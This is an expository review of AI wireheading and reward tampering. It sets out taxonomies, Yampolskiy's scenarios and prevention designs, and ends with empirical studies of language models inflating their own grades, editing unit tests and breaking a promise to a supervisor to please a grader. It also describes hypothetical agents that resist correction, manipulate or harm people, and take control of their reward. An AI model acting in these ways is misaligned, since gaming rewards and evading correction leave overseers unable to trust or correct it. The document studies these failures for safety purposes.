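Later papers have not settled on one classification. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes wireheading as direct manipulation of the reward channel, citing the 2019 paper, and lists specification gaming separately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting flawed rewards and exploiting poorly constrained environments, but calls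 the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments specify a task together.

The Alignment Forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology* separates four things that people call wireheading:

- specification gaming;
- tampering with the inputs to the reward function, which corresponds to kinds 3 and 4;
- tampering with the reward function, which is kind 2;
- tampering directly with the reward signal, which is kind 1 and the only one the post itself calls wireheading.

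This list has no separate entry for tampering with beliefs. The post also challenges the link between wireheading and embeddedness. Tampering with the reward function or signal requires an embedded agent, but tampering with inputs requires only that the reward function lacks access to the whole state. Input tampering can therefore happen in an ordinary simulation with a clear boundary around the agent. Majha and colleagues describe wireheading as misalignment that depends on the agent's embedded nature. By the post's account, that is true of kinds 1 and 2 but not of kinds 3 and 4.

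A more serious problem for the conjecture is that a trained agent may not be pursuing reward at all. According to the terminology post, the goal a policy learns can differ from its reward function. In an example from a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, designers train an AI to raise air pressure, which also reduces the cosmic radiation that reaches the ground. The AI learns to care about blocking radiation and eventually encloses the Earth in an iron shell. The reward function could be flawless and untouched, and the agent might earn very little reward. This is neither wireheading nor gaming, since both are ways of getting high reward.

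AIXI cannot fail in this way, because it maximises reward by construction. Everitt and colleagues explicitly set learned goals aside, and Majha and colleagues restrict their division to preprogrammed reward functions in the body of their paper. The conjecture is more plausible with those limits than as a claim about all misalignment, but it must still account for the vacuum cleaner and the GPS bug.

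### Yampolskiy's scenarios

Yampolskiy published a list of wireheading scenarios in 2014, which the 2019 paper does not cite. The historical link between the two is Everitt and Hutter, who cite a later book by Yampolskiy when they describe direct corruption of the reward signal as the quintessential wireheading problem.

Yampolskiy begins with two real cases from Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules and goals. In the first, Eurisko changed its rules to value avoiding errors as much as making discoveries, then met its new goal by shutting itself off. This is close to kind 2. In the second, a rule searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them, which gave it a high rating too. It falsified the record on which its rating depended, much as in kind 3. But this rule was only one component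 of Eurisko, while the 2019 diagrams are for a single agent with a single reward.

The other scenarios concern future machines. Neither author group compared the two lists, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Yampolskiy's scenario | What the machine does | Closest place in the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stimulation | Simulates a press of its reward button | Kind 1 |
| Easier goal | Rewrites its reward function to reward something trivial | Kind 2 |
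| Reward inflation | Awards itself a million points for an action that used to earn one | Kind 2 |
| Sensory illusions | Creates a virtual world in which it has completed the task | Kinds 3 and 4 |
| Ontological crisis | Deliberately changes the concepts it uses to describe the world, disabling part of its reward mechanism | Kinds 5 and 6 |
| Reward loop | Repeats a simple action that earns a partial reward | Specification gaming |
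| Changing human desires | Manipulates people so that they are easier to satisfy | None |
| Resource overconsumption | Turns matter into memory to store an ever larger reward | A consequence of seeking reward |
| Killing humans | Removes people who might interfere with its reward | A consequence of seeking reward |

Some of the matches are loose. An ontological crisis is tampering only when it is deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, when new information makes the agent's old concepts obsolete. Direct stimulation includes hijacking part of the environment to press the button, which could count as kind 1 or as a change to the state, depending on where the agent's boundary is drawn.

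Yampolskiy also remarks that machines could modify their sensors, memory, program or model of the world. This list covers most of the parts in the 2019 diagrams, including those behind kinds 4 to 6. The diagrams also show when each change would benefit the agent. The last two rows of the table, on seizing resources and killing people, instead describe what an agent might do to enlarge or protect its reward, whichever part it had tampered with.

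The real gap in the paper's list is the case where an agent changes human desires. The 2019 diagrams show the human only as the writer of the initial functions, whom the agent's actions can't affect. Krakovna and colleagues give a milder example, a traffic-routing system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. If the reward depends on satisfying those users, their preferences help determine it, even though those preferences are outside the machine.

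## Which kinds of wireheading a designer can prevent

Majha and colleagues discuss prevention only briefly. They consider belief-based reward, Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's model of the world, and note that an agent free to correct its designer's mistakes is harder to predict. Everitt and Hutter, in a 2018 report, and Everitt and colleagues, in a paper on reward tampering revised in 2021, discuss prevention more fully and look for agents that have nothing to gain from tampering. Locking or encrypting the reward may work for a while, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

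### Scoring the future with the current reward function

At time t, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total of future rewards. Leaving out discounting, the total is

ordinary objective = Σ_k R_k(s_k)

where k runs over the future steps. Each future state earns whatever the reward function in place at that step assigns to it, so the agent can raise the total by editing the function. The alternative changes one subscript:

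current-function objective = Σ_k R_t(s_k)

Here the agent's current reward function, R_t, scores every future state. The agent's next action cannot change R_t, because R_t already exists. Overwriting future reward signals does not raise the score either, because they do not appear in the formula. This is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and Hutter called "simulation optimization" in 2018. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

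The cleaning robot, with reward that depends on its observations, now has these returns:

| What the robot does | Ordinary objective | Current-function objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 6 | 6 |
| Tampers with the reward signal or reward function | 9 | 0 |
| Tampers with the observation or observation function | 9 | 9 |

If a cleaning robot judges its plans by its current reward function, tampering with that function scores 0 because the room would still look dirty. But the robot will still tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera, because the current function gives that image full reward.

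The method needs a sharp boundary between the reward function and the rest of the world. If the designer treats the reward function as part of a larger state, as in the relabelling argument, the current reward function becomes a fixed function R′ that applies whatever function the state contains. R′ gives every future state the reward R_k(s_k), which is the ordinary objective again, so tampering with the reward function earns 9. The boundary is easy to draw when the reward function is a separate program, but much harder when a person supplies the reward by pressing a button, because the agent can then only guess at the function from signals it may have corrupted.

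The agent must also be able to predict a future and score it in separate steps. Many learning algorithms are model-free: they learn which actions lead to high reward without building an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter saw no way to separate prediction from scoring in a model-free agent and left the problem open.

### Protecting the reward function or ignoring changes to it

Sometimes a designer finds a mistake in the reward function and needs to change it. An agent that always uses its current function may then undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to plan when its reward function may change.

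A protective agent plans knowing that its later actions will serve whatever reward function it has by then, so it has a reason to preserve the current one. An indifferent agent plans as if it will always serve the current function, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a change.

In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a modifiable reward, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent passes the user, who corrects it. Both the protective and the indifferent agent leave the special reward tiles alone, but only the protective agent avoids the user.

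Suppose a rock in the goal area earns 1 per step under the faulty function, and the agent has 10 steps. The direct route passes the user and delivers the rock after 4 steps, while a detour takes 6. An indifferent agent values the direct route at 6 and the detour at 4, so it takes the direct route and receives the correction. A protective agent predicts that after the correction it would leave the rock outside, so it values the direct route at 0 and takes the detour.

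These results depend on several assumptions:

- The reward function is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on which reward function is in place at the time.
- For the protective agent, the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.
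- Some working reward function always exists.

A protective agent guards against hackers and avoids damaging its reward function while improving itself. An indifferent agent accepts corrections but does nothing to prevent sabotage. Everitt and Hutter add that correcting an indifferent agent may not correct any helper agents it has built. Indifference still seems better whenever the designer doubts the reward function, because a protective agent would defend a mistaken one as firmly as a correct one.

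Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that anticipate correction. In one design, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent cannot change this function, so it can only try to learn more about it. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. In another design, the agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

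Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, which it might do by forcefully interrogating the user. The first design also requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. If she gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

The kind of feedback matters too. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward because they like the state of the world, it may conclude that they were satisfied because the reward was sent. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to take control of the reward.

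### Preventing false observations

A reward function based only on the latest image cannot distinguish a clean floor from a photograph of one. A reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could do better, because that history would include the robot's act of covering its camera. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy, meaning one without random choices, reliably performs the task, then a suitable history-based reward function exists, namely one that rewards only that policy.

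Majha, Sarkar and Zagami give the example of a grid where the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its own view. A reward function can prevent this by rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. However, a designer who knows the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function must reward success without specifying in advance how the agent will achieve it, and finding one may be as hard as the original task.

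Judging histories also does not stop an agent from replacing its reward function, because the old function cannot penalise anything once it has been replaced. To prevent this, the designer would have to combine judging histories with current-reward-function optimisation.

Belief-based reward uses the agent's beliefs as a summary of the history. The reward function must score those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find a belief that the function wrongly scores as success. The observations must also reveal progress at least some of the time, because beliefs contain no information that was missing from the history. A robot that never sees under the sofa cannot learn from its camera whether it has cleaned there. A reward function can reduce this problem by giving reward only when success is clear, which encourages the agent to look.

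Hibbard argued that agents do not wirehead if their goals depend on the state of their world model. Everitt and Hutter formalised this argument in 2016 and found that the proof needs an extra assumption. Without that assumption, one can construct an agent whose goal directly favours deceiving itself, so defining goals this way does not guarantee that an agent won't wirehead.

A third remedy, described in the 2018 report, is to train a "reward predictor" on human feedback while the agent runs. If the agent feeds itself false images, the human can report that things are going badly, and the predictor learns to stop rewarding those images. The agent must then do something useful or find a new trick. How well this works depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how many tricks are available.

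Learning rewards from user feedback fails if the agent also controls the feedback. Everitt and Hutter imagine an AI that runs a city and learns what residents want through a web form. It discovers that it can submit the form itself, and soon approves all of its own actions. Their main defence is feedback about situations other than the present one, such as comparisons between past events. Comparing several sources makes the reward predictor less likely to be misled by one corrupted situation, though sustained false feedback might still mislead it.

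### Preventing belief tampering

With belief-based reward, the robot can also tamper with its stored belief and its belief update function. Everitt and colleagues deal with these much as they dealt with the reward function. Their agent has a predictive model that forecasts what will happen and also forms the agent's beliefs, as the update function does. When the agent plans, it scores the beliefs that its current model would form in each possible future.

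Suppose the robot considers replacing its update function with one that always returns "clean". Its current model predicts that the room will stay dirty and would produce the belief that it is dirty, so the plan scores 0. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an indifferent agent has no incentive to influence its future predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. A protective agent may have an incentive to preserve its model, so it could resist retraining that would improve it.

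This partly settles a question Majha and colleagues left open, whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent belief tampering. Exact updating matters less than which model the agent uses to score its plans. A perfect Bayesian reasoner still has a reason to edit its memory if it seeks reward based on whatever belief is stored there. An agent that updates only approximately has no reason to replace its update function if it scores plans with the current one.

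The 2021 result concerns the predictive model, so it gives a less complete answer for the stored belief. Overwriting the belief earns nothing if the agent scores the beliefs that its current model would compute from the true history. If the agent instead scores the beliefs it forecasts its memory will contain, including its own edits, tampering still earns 9. A designer would have to make sure that the planner scores beliefs computed from the true history.

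Everitt and colleagues argue that a designer can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function or that function's inputs by combining belief-based reward with indifference to changes in the reward function. Their argument relies on assumptions they consider reasonable.

Removing these incentives does not correct a badly specified reward. The racing boat that circles for points would keep circling, because circling scores well under the reward function its designers wrote. Human feedback can help, but only by changing the goal, which is a separate task from preventing the agent from tampering with it.

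### Yampolskiy's case against the simpler remedies

Some remedies in Yampolskiy's review try to block the agent's access to its reward function. Lenat, for instance, responded to Eurisko's behaviour by separating the reward function's code from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but to backfire with a superintelligent one. Such a system might be less capable without access to its reward function, break the security directly or through a third party, or pressure its designers. Automatically resetting the function after each edit is no better, because the agent can keep repeating the edit.

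Several researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes thought that an advanced agent would protect its own goals. Steve Omohundro's example is a chess machine that values winning games and stores a count of its wins in memory. The machine could increase the count directly, but it would not, because its model of the world would show that this wins no games. A protective agent that scores the future with its current goal reasons this way.

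Yampolskiy replies that no real agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. If it judged such changes with 99% accuracy, a superintelligent machine making trillions of decisions per second would still go wrong almost as soon as it started running.

The arithmetic is right for a long series of risky changes. If each change has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 changes and 63% after 100. But few of the trillions of decisions need to involve self-modification, and an agent can decline any change whose effects it cannot predict. Some wrong judgments, such as rejecting a good change, would also be harmless.

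The argument also assumes that nobody catches the errors. If an independent check stopped 99% of the bad changes, the failure rate would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the total risk over 1,000 changes would be only about 10%. Yampolskiy's point still has some force, because a badly altered agent might disable the check, and at any fixed failure rate an agent that never stops changing itself will almost certainly fail eventually. This is a good reason to limit self-modification, but it does not show that the machine would fail at once.

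### Whether trained systems have these incentives

All these designs are for agents that plan to maximise reward. A trained model may not pursue reward at all, and a causal influence diagram can only rule out an incentive to tamper, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

The November 2025 study *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* compared three conditions:

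- **Control:** the model answers, and an external score is its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and grades its own answer, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is its reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence news summaries. Each model trained for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition.

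Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the inflation occurred without any reward for high grades. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and near or below zero in the Honest condition. On arithmetic, Mistral-7B learned to inflate its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75.

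This shows that reward can train a model to corrupt its own evaluation, but not that the model was trying to get reward. Training strengthens whatever outputs precede a high reward, and here a high grade always led to a high reward, so the habit could develop without the model planning it. The practical remedy is to keep the model's grade out of its reward. Current-reward-function optimisation is harder to apply, because the reward function is part of the training system and the model may contain no copy of it to plan with.

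In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models act on beliefs about reward. They studied "reward-seeking", which means doing what one believes will be rewarded by the grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to test cases where the grader's rewards and the developers' wishes conflict.

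They did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style it had learned the grader prefers 80% of the time, and the second used that same style 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

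Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. The side they took changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leadership.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The rates of promise-breaking were:

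| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

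The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the unit tests that determined their reward, which is close to tampering with the reward function. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version Redwood trained. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

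These results make the diagrams' central assumption more plausible for trained models, because beliefs about reward changed what the models did. But pleasing a grader is not in itself wireheading, and the o3 checkpoints that broke their promises could do so without tampering with their reward. The upward trend also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it was weaker on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, although Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the trend and none adequately accounted for it.
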